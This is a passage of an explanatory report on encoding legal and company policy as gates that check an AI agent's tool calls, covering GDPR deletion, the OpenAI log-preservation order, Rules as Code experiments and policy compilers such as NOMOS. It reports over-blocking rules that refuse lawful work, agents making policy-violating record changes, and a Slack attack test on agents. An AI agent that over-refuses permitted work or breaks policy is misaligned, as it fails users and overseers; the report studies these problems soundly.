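The 30 days approximate the GDPR's deadline, which requires action "without undue delay" and within one month, with a possible extension of two months. For a request that arrives on 31 January, one month ends on the last day of February, but 30 days end on 1 or 2 March, so the formula's deadline would be too late. *Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić) also discusses an immediate version, which orders the deletion as soon as the request arrives. The paper describes this version as possibly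 closer to the spirit of "without undue delay", but leaves the interpretation open.

The formula also contains no floors, exceptions or holds. Used alone, it would delete Claire's agreement on 9 February 2024, more than four months before the SEC's rule allows it. One way to correct this is to start the countdown only when the record is due for deletion, after the floors have passed and a lawyer has dealt with any conflict:

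```
ALWAYS ( FORALL record.
  deletion_due(record) IMPLIES
  WITHIN 30 DAYS ( delete(record) OR on_hold(record) ) )
```

A hold now satisfies the rule, so the software no longer has to delete the record. The engineer must also have the software create a new deletion_due event when the hold is released. Otherwise the obligation disappears when the hold begins, and the software never deletes the record.

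The same system should still refuse premature deletions. In WhyEnf's model, the software can either cause or block a given type of event, but not both. The engineer can get around this by defining an agent's attempt to delete a record as one type of event, which the software can block, and a scheduled deletion as another, which it can cause.

### What the tests measured

The Zurich group tested WhyEnf on a real system's log, which covered 515 days and contained 5,630 events. They replayed the log at up to several million times its original speed and measured how long the tool took to respond. The longest delay was 96 milliseconds across all the rules and 19 milliseconds for the deletion rule. A later tool, EnfGuard, is faster. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, reports an average delay of 0.28 milliseconds and a maximum of 2 milliseconds for the deletion rule.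 EnfGuard supported all 39 rules in the paper's tests and enforced all but one in real time.

Retention deadlines run for days or years, so speed is not the obstacle. The tests are weaker evidence on whether deletion would work in practice. The log contained only eight deletion requests, which the researchers had inferred from events labelled "Abort". They also had no access to the original system, so the tool's commands did not delete anything.

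*Enforcing the GDPR* comes closer to practice. Hublet and colleagues rebuilt three web applications: a microblog, a conference manager and a health-record manager. The software tags each piece of user input and copies the tag to any data derived from that input. When a user requests erasure, the system finds every table, row and field with the tag and deletes each one or resets it to a default value. It also notifies other organisations that received the data.

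Ordinary operations, including erasure, took less than 75 milliseconds. In their later overview, Basin and colleagues report an added delay of at most 10 milliseconds for this system. That matches the earlier figure for computation inside the applications, but most of the running time was spent waiting for the enforcement software's decisions.

Software of this kind also depends on developers to ensure that each action in the system reports the right event, as *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues) explains. If an application marks a record as inactive but reports "delete", the formula is satisfied even though the data are still there.

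Kalinowski et al. (2025) worked with a legal expert to derive 16 requirements from the GDPR that software can technically enforce, then tested three frameworks for web applications. Storage limitation is hard to include in such a list. The Zurich group encoded it for WhyEnf as a rule that the system must eventually delete whatever it collects. That rule has no deadline, so WhyEnf can enforce it only through a stricter rule with a fixed number of days. WhyEnf can enforce a limit of 40 days or 4,000, but somebody else has to decide how long is "necessary".

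### Who chooses the number of days?

The EDPB's review suggests that many organisations find it difficult to work out retention periods. In 2025, 32 data-protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The authorities used different methods to choose whom to contact, so the results are better evidence of which problems recur than of how common each one is. One organisation could not work out separate retention periods for its various activities, so it applied the longest period to all of them.

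An engineer might choose the same solution because it guarantees that the software never deletes anything too early, but it keeps most of the data for longer than the GDPR allows. The review recommends a "data deletion matrix", a table that lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. An engineer can encode this table directly. For an international firm, the table should also name the country whose law sets each minimum retention period, since a foreign retention duty may not justify refusing an erasure request.

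The matrix helps only if the software can identify the type of data. This is easy for a signed account agreement in a database, but not for free text. Rule 17a-4 covers a broker's communications "relating to its business as such". An employee's email about lunch doesn't qualify, but one that also mentions a customer's order probably does. A language model could sort millions of such messages, but its errors would cause some to be deleted unlawfully and others to be kept too long. A firm can have a person review uncertain messages, or keep them all for the full three years and accept that some should have been deleted sooner.

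Exceptions need judgement too. According to the EDPB, some organisations apply the exceptions in Article 17(3) automatically, without assessing individual requests. An agent that refused every erasure request from a customer with an unpaid invoice would repeat this mistake, because the firm may need the invoice for a legal claim but not the customer's browsing history. The software can collect the relevant dates, propose an exception, and let the legal team decide whether to refuse the request.

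Backups create another problem, which half of the responding authorities raised. An organisation may have good reason not to alter a backup, since it needs an intact copy after an attack. The EDPB says the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The list of requests must therefore survive the restoration, and the deletion software must run before agents regain access.

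When a retention period ends, software at one organisation in the review moves the person's data to a separate system that employees cannot access, then permanently erases the data a month later. This leaves a month to notice if an agent or an encoding error has triggered the deletion too early. The organisation must count that month towards the retention ceiling.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

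In 2025, a US court order overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule. The company normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to stop deleting its output logs (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). In the words of a second order, the company had to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

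In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order required it to disregard legal, contractual and regulatory commitments. On 16 May, Wang refused to reconsider the order. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Duane Morris) explains that the court thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. At a hearing later that month, Wang said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), but it still had no end date.

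District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports Stein's view that the court could infer some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. On that reasoning, the conversations users most wanted to delete could be the most useful evidence.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business customers who used the models through OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or customers whose contracts provided for no data retention. OpenAI had never stored that last group's data, so it had nothing to preserve.

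To comply, OpenAI switched off its 30-day deletion rule and moved the logs to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. A gate that only refused deletions would have let other staff and software reach conversations that users thought they had deleted.

The parties later agreed that, from 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A company that didn't record where each request came from at the time couldn't separate these logs afterwards, and one that encoded the hold as a single on-off switch for all records couldn't release only some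 of them.

For more than four months, the order had also applied to European users, some of whom had a right to erasure. In response to a question on its website about whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said it was complying because it had to follow the law. The US order was not an obligation under EU or member-state law, so OpenAI would have needed another justification in Europe, such as the exception for legal claims. Software could have found the conflicting dates for every affected conversation, but it could not have determined which law OpenAI should break if no exception applied.

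### Copies in memory, logs, embeddings and summaries

An agent that reads Claire's agreement may leave copies in places that aren't listed in the retention schedule. Its log may contain the full text the database returned. It may save a note about her fees in its memory, which stores information for later tasks. A search tool may turn the agreement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and lets software find similar passages. The agent may also include her details in a summary of 40 customers.

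If the broker deletes only the original, these copies remain. Hublet and colleagues note that the GDPR's definition of personal data generally includes derived data, so the copies need ceilings too. The original's floor doesn't automatically apply to them, because keeping the original already satisfies the duty to keep the agreement. But a copy can be a record in its own right. An email from the agent to Claire about her account is a business communication that the broker must keep for at least three years. Rule 17a-4 also covers internal memoranda, so lawyers will need to decide whether messages between two agents count.

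Saving a note to memory is often a tool call, so a gate can require each note to carry the IDs of the records the agent used, and give the note the earliest deletion deadline among them. The gate should supply those IDs from its own log of earlier reads, since the model could omit one. The same method works for an embedding if the search tool stores the source record's ID beside it. When the broker deletes the agreement, the software can delete every linked embedding and note.

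Erasing one customer's data from a summary of 40 is harder. The tags in *Enforcing the GDPR* work because the applications are written in a language that tracks how each input affects each output. A language model doesn't provide that information, so a cautious system would have to tag the whole summary with all 40 customers. Erasing Claire's data would then delete information about the other 39. The broker could have the agent write a new summary from the remaining records, if it still has them. Removing Claire's name may not be enough, because other details could still identify her. The EDPB found that some organisations relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion.

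The broker needs logs to investigate an agent's mistakes and to show that its gate worked, but a log with complete tool results becomes a second customer database. An entry with the record's number, the fields requested and the gate's decision is usually enough to check whether the gate applied its rules correctly. The entry is still personal data while the number identifies Claire, but it reveals much less about her. The broker can then delete the full results after a few weeks and keep the shorter entries for longer, unless a hold applies to both.

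A hold also has to reach all these copies. In the lawsuit over fees, the agent's note might show what the broker knew about Claire's complaint, information that isn't in the agreement. If the hold covers only the customer database, an agent that clears its memory at the end of each task could destroy the note while the gate protects the agreement.

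## Where does legal language resist encoding?

Each of the three sector rules left some decisions to a person, such as whether a second opinion counts as treatment or how long a firm needs a customer's data. The causes also appear in much simpler laws outside hospitals and finance, including a park by-law and a speed limit.

### Words with unclear edges

The best-known example of legal language that resists encoding comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule banning vehicles from a public park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether the ban covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this open texture. A word has a core of clear cases and a margin of doubtful ones, and nobody can list all the doubtful ones in advance.

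To encode a ban on vehicles, an engineer could define a vehicle as anything with a motor that weighs more than 50 kg. The program could then classify every object, but it would keep out heavy electric wheelchairs. Whether the ban ought to cover wheelchairs depends on its purpose, which might be safety, quiet or clean air, and the definition leaves that purpose out. The engineer can add an exemption for wheelchairs, but the same question would arise for delivery robots.

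Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because the legislator sets the number in advance. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because the driver, and perhaps later a judge, must decide what is reasonable in heavy rain or near a school.

Under Australian copyright law, a court judging someone who let others copy a work must consider, among other things, whether that person took "reasonable steps" to prevent the copying. For a library with a public photocopier, a warning notice might or might not be enough. The Copyright Act lists matters the court must take into account, but the word "include" before the list leaves the court free to consider others. A program that scored the library only on the listed matters would wrongly treat the list as complete.

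### Exceptions that defeat a rule

An ambulance may need to enter the park. Logicians call a rule defeasible if an exception can defeat it, and they have built logics that handle this directly. Each rule gets a label, and the encoder ranks the rules that can conflict. Australian copyright law has an exception for "fair dealing" with a work for research, which an encoder could write in simplified form like this:

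```
r1: copies_work AND NOT has_licence        =>  infringes
r2: copies_work AND fair_dealing_research  =>  NOT infringes
r2 > r1
```

The last line means that r2 wins when both rules apply. The program reaches a conclusion only if some rule supports it and every opposing rule either doesn't apply or ranks lower. Without the last line, it would reach no conclusion about a student who fairly copies a chapter for research without a licence. That may be acceptable in a tool that advises a lawyer, but a gate needs a decision for every call, so the engineer must also choose what happens when the rules conflict.

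In the Cedar policy language, forbid rules always override permit rules, so an exception to a prohibition has to go inside the forbid rule. This works for exceptions that somebody has written down. But if a by-law bans vehicles from a park, a court might also excuse a driver who entered to escape a flood, even though the by-law has no exception for floods. Ranking one rule above another also doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular use was "fair".

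### Cross-references, ambiguity and silence

The meaning of a provision often depends on text elsewhere. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Code-ifying the Law* that the US Code defines "child" several dozen times. The word refers to a family relationship in inheritance law and an age in alcohol law. An encoder who searches for the term can easily copy a definition from the wrong field.

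Sentence structure causes a different problem. Suppose a park sign reads: "No cycling or dog walking after dark without a light." The ban on cycling could apply only after dark, or all day:

```
Reading 1: forbid if (cycling OR dog_walking)
                     AND after_dark AND NOT has_light

Reading 2: forbid if cycling
                     OR (dog_walking AND after_dark AND NOT has_light)
```

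Most people would choose the first reading without noticing the second. Code has to make the grouping explicit, so the encoder must choose one.

Sometimes the law lacks a rule that a program needs. A speed limit sets how fast people may drive, but it may not settle how many offences a driver commits by speeding for ten minutes. A police officer with a speed gun would probably record one. A sensor that takes a reading every second would record 600 readings over the limit, so a program needs a rule for grouping them into offences.

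### When the law changes afterwards

An amendment that changes one number in a law can require other changes to the program. If a legislature extends copyright from 50 years after the author's death to 70, the engineer can easily update the number, but the program must also handle works whose copyright expired under the old limit and keep the old rule for disputes about earlier copying.

New court decisions are harder to track because they can change what a provision means without changing its words. Courts in different places can also disagree. US federal appeals courts are split between two main tests for whether repaying a student loan would cause "undue hardship" under bankruptcy law, so an encoding that is right in New York could be wrong in Missouri. Encoders also can't always ask a court in advance what a statute means. Australian federal courts, for example, decide only actual disputes.

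### Vagueness and complexity

Complexity and vagueness need different remedies. A law is complex if it has many conditions, exceptions and cross-references, even when each of them is clear. Computers handle complexity well once somebody has encoded the structure correctly. A law is vague if it leaves the boundary of a term unsettled. More precise code can't fix this, because any boundary in the code is one the programmer added.

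Better drafting can reduce complexity. *Law Smells* (2021) borrows from software engineering the idea of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. A drafter could refactor a law by replacing five scattered definitions of the same thing with one. Replacing "reasonable steps" with "a notice at least 30 cm wide" would not be refactoring, because it would change what the law requires.

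Encoding can still be useful for finding vague and ambiguous passages. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that formalising a body of law forces people to understand it more deeply. But the people doing the encoding need access to someone who can answer the questions that arise. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, reports from interviews at a French government agency that programmers spent hours on the phone with lawyers because the written specifications were incomplete or ambiguous.

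### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

A speed limit seems like an ideal rule to encode, since checking it means comparing two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this with 52 programmers, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets, using a car's speed as recorded by a sensor during an hour-long commute. The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

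For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings were one offence or many, and whether to tolerate speeds slightly over the limit. Shay and colleagues varied the instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", and some of its members found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would. Other programmers received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Because the instructions differed, the full range of ticket counts overstates how much programmers with identical instructions would disagree.

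The students had no legal training, and no court reviewed the tickets. But every program used the same data, so the disagreement came from the programmers' choices and their instructions, not from measurement errors. A similar gap could affect an agent's permissions. For example, a limit of five refunds a day leaves unclear whether a refund paid in two parts counts once or twice.

The drive also showed why a literal encoding can be unfair. On hills, the car exceeded the speed limit even with cruise control set to it, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to comply. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that only one of the programmers agreed to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and she wanted a hidden exemption for herself.

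### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded parts of the Copyright Act in a two-week experiment. In the first week, they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, then each separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and how people infringe it.

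The researchers wrote a program that measured the similarity of two files by dividing the number of shared terms, or shared rules, by the average number per file. If one coder defined 40 terms, another defined 60, and 10 matched, the similarity would be 10 out of 50, or 20%. The researchers then standardised details such as capital letters and verb tenses by hand and ran the comparison again.

| What the program compared | Week 1, before discussion | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
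|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The clean-up alone raised the similarity of terms in the first week from 4.3% to 39.6%, so much of the initial difference was in naming and style. Style also partly explains the low figures for rules. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two. The program counted these as different, although they always give the same result. The figures therefore measure how similar the files looked, not how often they would produce the same decision in a case.

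Discussion clearly helped the coders use the same vocabulary, but part of that gain came from all of them working from the list they had just agreed on. They also encoded different sections in the second week, which may have been easier. With only three participants, we can't predict how other teams would do.

Some of the differences between the three coders were about legal interpretation. The Act lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether copying for research is fair. One coder treated these as ordinary conditions instead of duties. Another combined "research or study" into one term, while a colleague kept the two apart. Either purpose is enough for the exception, so the choice makes no difference until a court interprets "research" more narrowly than "study". An Australian court has already considered the two words separately, which favours keeping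 them apart.

A shared vocabulary doesn't reveal disagreements of this kind unless coders record why they chose each reading. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for legal coding based on the idea that translating a legal text into rules implicitly explains it. If coders wrote that explanation down, a reviewer could compare their interpretations directly.

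### Adding a lawyer to the team

Escher and colleagues tested the common advice to put a lawyer and a programmer on the same team. Fifteen teams each built a tool to tell people which of their debts would survive bankruptcy. Nine had only one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Under the part of the statute they encoded, bankruptcy does not cancel debts for fraud or family support, and it cancels student loans only if repaying them would cause undue hardship.

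Most of this language is complex but not vague. A debtor may have all three kinds of debt, so a tool has to assess each one separately. Only two of the 15 tools did so correctly, one from each type of team. Some tools implied that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Others stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support and never asked about student loans.

The law students generally understood the statute, but the outlines they gave their partners often didn't specify what should happen after each answer. The programmers filled the gaps with guesses. In half of the mixed teams, the law student didn't help test the tool. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the code worked, kept returning to the statute, and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code.

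The teams handled the vague phrase "undue hardship" very differently:

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer science teams (9) | Mixed teams (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Copied a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored it and treated every student loan as uncancellable | 1 | 0 |
| Encoded a stricter test than the courts use | 0 | 5 |
| Told the user to consult a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

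The law students knew the phrase was vague, but most thought a computer needed a sharp boundary. Many replaced the courts' "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. One team's tool asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or "minimal basic necessities". Judges allow debtors more than that, including small comforts such as a pet.

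The participants were students who spent about three hours on the work, including a warm-up task. Professional teams with more time and proper testing might do much better. The groups are too small to show whether adding a lawyer helps, since one success in six is hardly distinguishable from one in nine. The study is stronger evidence that teams can fail to notice their own errors. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were.

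### The case against fixing one reading

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that encoders long treated their work as literal translation, but researchers now question that approach and look for better ways to interpret the law. Some critics argue that better interpretation would not be enough, because encoders still have to choose one reading before anyone knows the facts of a case.

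*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) argues that a written law can support several readings, so a person can dispute the one an official has applied. An independent court then chooses a reading and gives reasons for it, which lets the law adapt to new circumstances while remaining fairly predictable. It also argues that when officials put the law into code, they combine making, interpreting and applying it, and the person affected encounters only the result. Programmers can add rules for new circumstances, but they can't foresee every circumstance that will arise.

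Hildebrandt adds that people may have to describe their situation in categories that don't fit it, and then be able to appeal only in those same terms. Laurence Diver calls this approach "computational legalism", which confuses strict rule-following with the rule of law. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes a spectrum of effects on law that starts with machine-readable documents and continues with software that analyses rules. A gate has a more direct effect than either, because it stops the action.

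Even perfect encoding would not solve the problem of overly strict enforcement. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), who include the researchers behind the speeding experiment, argue that legislators wrote many laws expecting lenient enforcement, so enforcing them every time changes their effect without changing their text. They accept that automation can make decisions more consistent and reduce bias, but propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately preserve human intervention at another.

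Much of this criticism concerns governments and courts, and it applies less to a private organisation's gate. A hospital's encoding does not change what the law means, and a court can still find the encoding wrong. Hildebrandt accepts that decisions by such software remain open to challenge in court as long as the rule of law holds. But a lawsuit comes long after the refusal, and a patient may never learn that an encoded rule caused the refusal.

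### Internal policies, cautious rules and human review

One reply to the critics is that organisations already fix an interpretation in their internal policies, with or without software. This is convincing where the law leaves the interpretation to the organisation, as the minimum-necessary standard largely does, but weaker where the courts decide, as with undue hardship.

A written policy also leaves more room for judgement than code does. An employee who sees that a policy makes no sense in an unusual case can ask a manager or make an exception and explain it later. A gate blocks the call every time until somebody changes the rule. Encoding also creates choices that the people who wrote the policy never considered, and a programmer may make them without telling anyone. Robohub reports that, after the speeding experiment, Shay and colleagues warned against leaving such choices to outside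 contractors because the choices require actual rule-making authority.

An organisation can also handle unclear legal language by encoding a rule more strictly than the law requires, for example by refusing any disclosure that may be unlawful. This protects against unlawful disclosures, but refusing can also cause harm. Withholding a patient's allergies from an emergency doctor could cause a serious injury, blocking an insurance payment could leave a family unable to afford treatment, and keeping patients from their own records could itself break the law. Where duties conflict, as they sometimes do over whether to keep or delete data, neither option is the cautious one.

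Even a low error rate can make most refusals wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are unlawful, and a strict rule blocks all 100 along with 3% of the 9,900 lawful ones. Then 297 of its 397 refusals, about three-quarters, are wrong.

Such errors can stay hidden. A debtor just above the poverty line might read in one of the bankruptcy tools that their loans can't be cancelled, and never apply to a court that would have cancelled them. Escher and colleagues also cite cases of automated systems wrongly telling families that they did not qualify for subsidised child care, and of people who died while waiting for benefits to resume after software had cut off their healthcare. Those cases involved various errors, not only excessive caution, but they show how much harm a wrong refusal can do. An organisation that adopts a strict rule should therefore review a sample of refusals as well as permissions.

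The best reply is that a gate can send hard cases to a person, but this works only if the encoder recognises which terms are vague. In the Australian experiment, coders marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that somebody would have to interpret them. A gate could hold any call that depends on a marked term. But none of the nine computer science teams recognised that "undue hardship" was vague. A gate built by those teams would have treated the hard cases as easy ones and sent none of them to a reviewer.

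People therefore also need a way to challenge decisions that the software treated as clear. At the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, the audience discussed software that wrongly flags lawful YouTube videos as copyright infringement and removes them. Harry Surden, who moderated the session, concluded that appealing a removal should be as easy as requesting one. For a hospital or bank, this means telling the employee or customer that a rule blocked the request and who can overrule the decision.

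The reviewer must also be free to disagree with the encoding. Hildebrandt asks whether a decision still counts as automated if a human makes it without understanding the software's output or having the power to depart from it. Checking only that the gate applied its rule correctly adds delay but no judgement, so the reviewer needs to be able to approve the request, record the reason and have the rule corrected. Doing so gives the next person with the same problem a better chance of a lawful answer.

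## Can language models translate written policy into working rules?

A language model can turn a page of policy into code within minutes. The code usually looks plausible, but it is harder to establish whether it enforces what the policy requires. Most of the evidence comes from company policies, such as an airline's rules for its service desk, which are much closer to code than a statute is. Baracaldo puts regulations such as HIPAA and the GDPR in a separate category because somebody has to break them down into smaller requirements before a machine can enforce them.

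### From policy document to gate

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler that turns a written policy into the rules for a gate. A language model does only one of its four steps.

NOMOS first uses ordinary code to split the policy into clauses and record the section each one came from. The model then reads each clause and proposes rules. For each rule, it must choose a condition from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and name the tools that the condition should block, rather than write code freely. In an earlier version without this list, the model sometimes produced rules that blocked exactly what the policy permitted. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, NOMOS has it propose rules five times and later keeps only those that most runs produced.

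In the third step, ordinary code compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, then repairs or rejects those that could not work. Finally, NOMOS writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection. One of the airline rules looks roughly like this:

```
type:       FORBIDDEN
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tools:      update_reservation_flights
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
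```

The last line keeps the policy sentence beside the rule so that a compliance officer can compare the two. A forbidden rule blocks the listed tools while its condition holds. NOMOS also has preconditions, which block a tool until a condition is met, such as the customer confirming the change. NOMOS generally uses preconditions for confirmations and authorisations, so that missing data stops the call.

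People still do an important part of the translation. For each field, they write the list of conditions, the program that evaluates each condition, and two tables, one listing the tools that can satisfy each condition and the other listing the arguments it reads. The customer-service policies needed 34 conditions. The model cannot encode a requirement that has no condition in the list.

### Rules that cannot work

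The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule therefore blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past authentication.

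A program can find this defect without understanding the policy. It removes from the rule any tool that could satisfy the rule's own condition:

```
repaired_tools = rule.tools
                 MINUS tools_that_satisfy(rule.condition)
```

The other checks are similar comparisons of names. Yu and colleagues counted how often each defect occurred:

| Defect | Example | Airline, 79 candidates | Retail, 53 candidates |
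|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | Authentication before any lookup | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | Customer approval to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | An insurance condition on the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | Authentication in a system with no authentication tool | 5 | 0 |
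| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | A compensation rule applied to every tool | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

Ten of the 79 airline candidates and five of the 53 retail candidates became separate rules in the gate. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates that the five runs produced, 42 for the airline and 45 for the retailer. NOMOS rejected the remaining 27 airline candidates and three retail candidates.

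The checks still made a large difference. In a separate test, the researchers took one fixed set of candidates for each policy and switched off all the checks. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

A larger model did not remove the problem. NOMOS uses a fairly small model that a company can run on its own computers. When Yu and colleagues gave the airline policy to a leading commercial model instead, six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool lacked. Another required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, although none of them could authenticate anyone. A newer model may make fewer such mistakes, but the checks take milliseconds, so there is little reason to skip them.

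NOMOS checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it misses deadlocks between rules. If one rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy a second rule, and the second blocks the tool needed to satisfy the first, both pass the check but together stop the agent.

### Fewer violations, and some that nobody counted

With the compiled gate, the share of record-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test. Yu and colleagues measured these rates with a separate set of hand-written rules.

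Part of the airline result comes from agents making fewer changes to records, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it. But they also completed more tasks, 47.6% against 39.2%, so the gate seems mainly to have stopped changes that should not have happened. That gain is not statistically significant for a single attempt at each task, but the gain in how often agents succeeded on two, three or four attempts in a row is significant. Retail task success hardly changed.

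Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 occurred because the compiler had produced no rule for two clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. It had extracted nothing from two of the airline policy's eight sections and four of the retail policy's twelve.

A different weakness is that a test cannot reveal a misread clause if the people who write the test misread it in the same way as the compiler. This happened with the basic-economy rule. The airline's policy lets a passenger on a basic-economy ticket pay for a better cabin as long as the flights stay the same, but the compiled rule blocks every use of the tool that changes flights, including these upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so all 228 refusals in the airline comparison matched them. The researchers found the error only when they had another model judge individual refusals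 against the full policy and then checked its answers. The error affected few calls.

### Replaying old sessions to find over-blocking

A rule can pass every structural check and still block the wrong action. In an early test on a telecom company's policy, one clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule's structure looked correct because it named a real tool and a real condition.

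To find such errors, NOMOS runs the new rules over recorded sessions in which an agent completed its task without a gate, and counts how many calls each rule would have refused. If the agent did the job properly, its calls were probably lawful, so a rule that refuses nearly all of them is probably wrong. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had attached the same condition to the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the condition from the payment request tool and keep it on the reactivation tool.

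NOMOS flags a rule that blocks at least 90% of the calls to a given tool. No airline or retail rule met that threshold, although one would have blocked five of six bookings. Most of these refusals came from the confirmation rule, because the unrestricted agent had often made a second change after getting only one "yes" from the customer. In live use, an agent can ask the customer again and continue.

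Replay is limited by its use of old recordings. A session can succeed even though one call in it broke the policy, so a refusal doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. The recording also continues as if nothing had been refused, while a live agent would change its plan. A rule that is wrong only in some cases can stay below the threshold, as the basic-economy rule did. If nobody in the recordings used a tool, replay can't test the rules for it.

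A rule can also block too much when it works exactly as intended. For a set of simulated tasks in the messaging service Slack, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that let the agent contact only people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. The compiled gate reduced the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many of them required the agent to act on something it had found by reading, such as a link posted by a colleague. Yu and colleagues did not run the replay on these tasks. It would probably have exposed the problem, but fixing it would have meant changing the policy rather than the code.

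### Other ways to catch errors

Palumbo and colleagues also use a model to translate policy into rules for their Datalog gate, which they call FORGE and first released as PCAS. A coverage check tests whether each requirement in the policy has at least one rule, to find omissions such as NOMOS's missing refund clause. A faithfulness check tests whether the text justifies each rule, to find rules that the model invented. Software then searches the Datalog for contradictions and for rules that add nothing. Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation itself carries no formal guarantee.

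The rules from Palumbo and colleagues, several dozen for each policy, helped agents modestly on the full airline and retail tests. Average task success across three leading models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues cite a much larger gain for the same system, from 58% to 98%, but that figure comes from six selected tasks. Agents still succeeded in 52 of the 68 airline sessions in which the gate refused something. These results show that carefully checked rules can work, but Palumbo and colleagues do not report how many errors the model's rules contained before the checks.

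A third approach is to test the code as software engineers would. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates access rules into Rego. Its model identifies who may do what to which resource, under which conditions and for what purpose. The tool then generates the Rego code and two tests for each policy, a positive test with a request the policy should allow and a negative test with one it should refuse.

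The tool first set aside 96 of the 485 policy statements as too ambiguous or not access rules, even though an earlier project had selected the statements as access rules. Of the 389 it accepted, 95.3% became code that compiled, meaning it had no errors that would stop it from running. Of those that compiled, 82.2% passed the positive test and 98.9% passed the negative one. Overall, 63% of the original 485 statements ended as code that ran and passed its positive test.

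The negative tests are also easy to pass, because the generated code refuses anything that no rule allows. A policy that allowed nothing would pass them all. The positive tests are better evidence of whether the rule works, but both kinds of test come from the same extracted parts as the code. Suppose a hospital's policy lets nurses change prescriptions with a doctor's approval, and the model misses the approval requirement. The code then lets any nurse change a prescription, and the positive test passes because it checks only that a nurse can. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise the risk of such correlated errors and plan to separate the writing of tests from the writing of rules.

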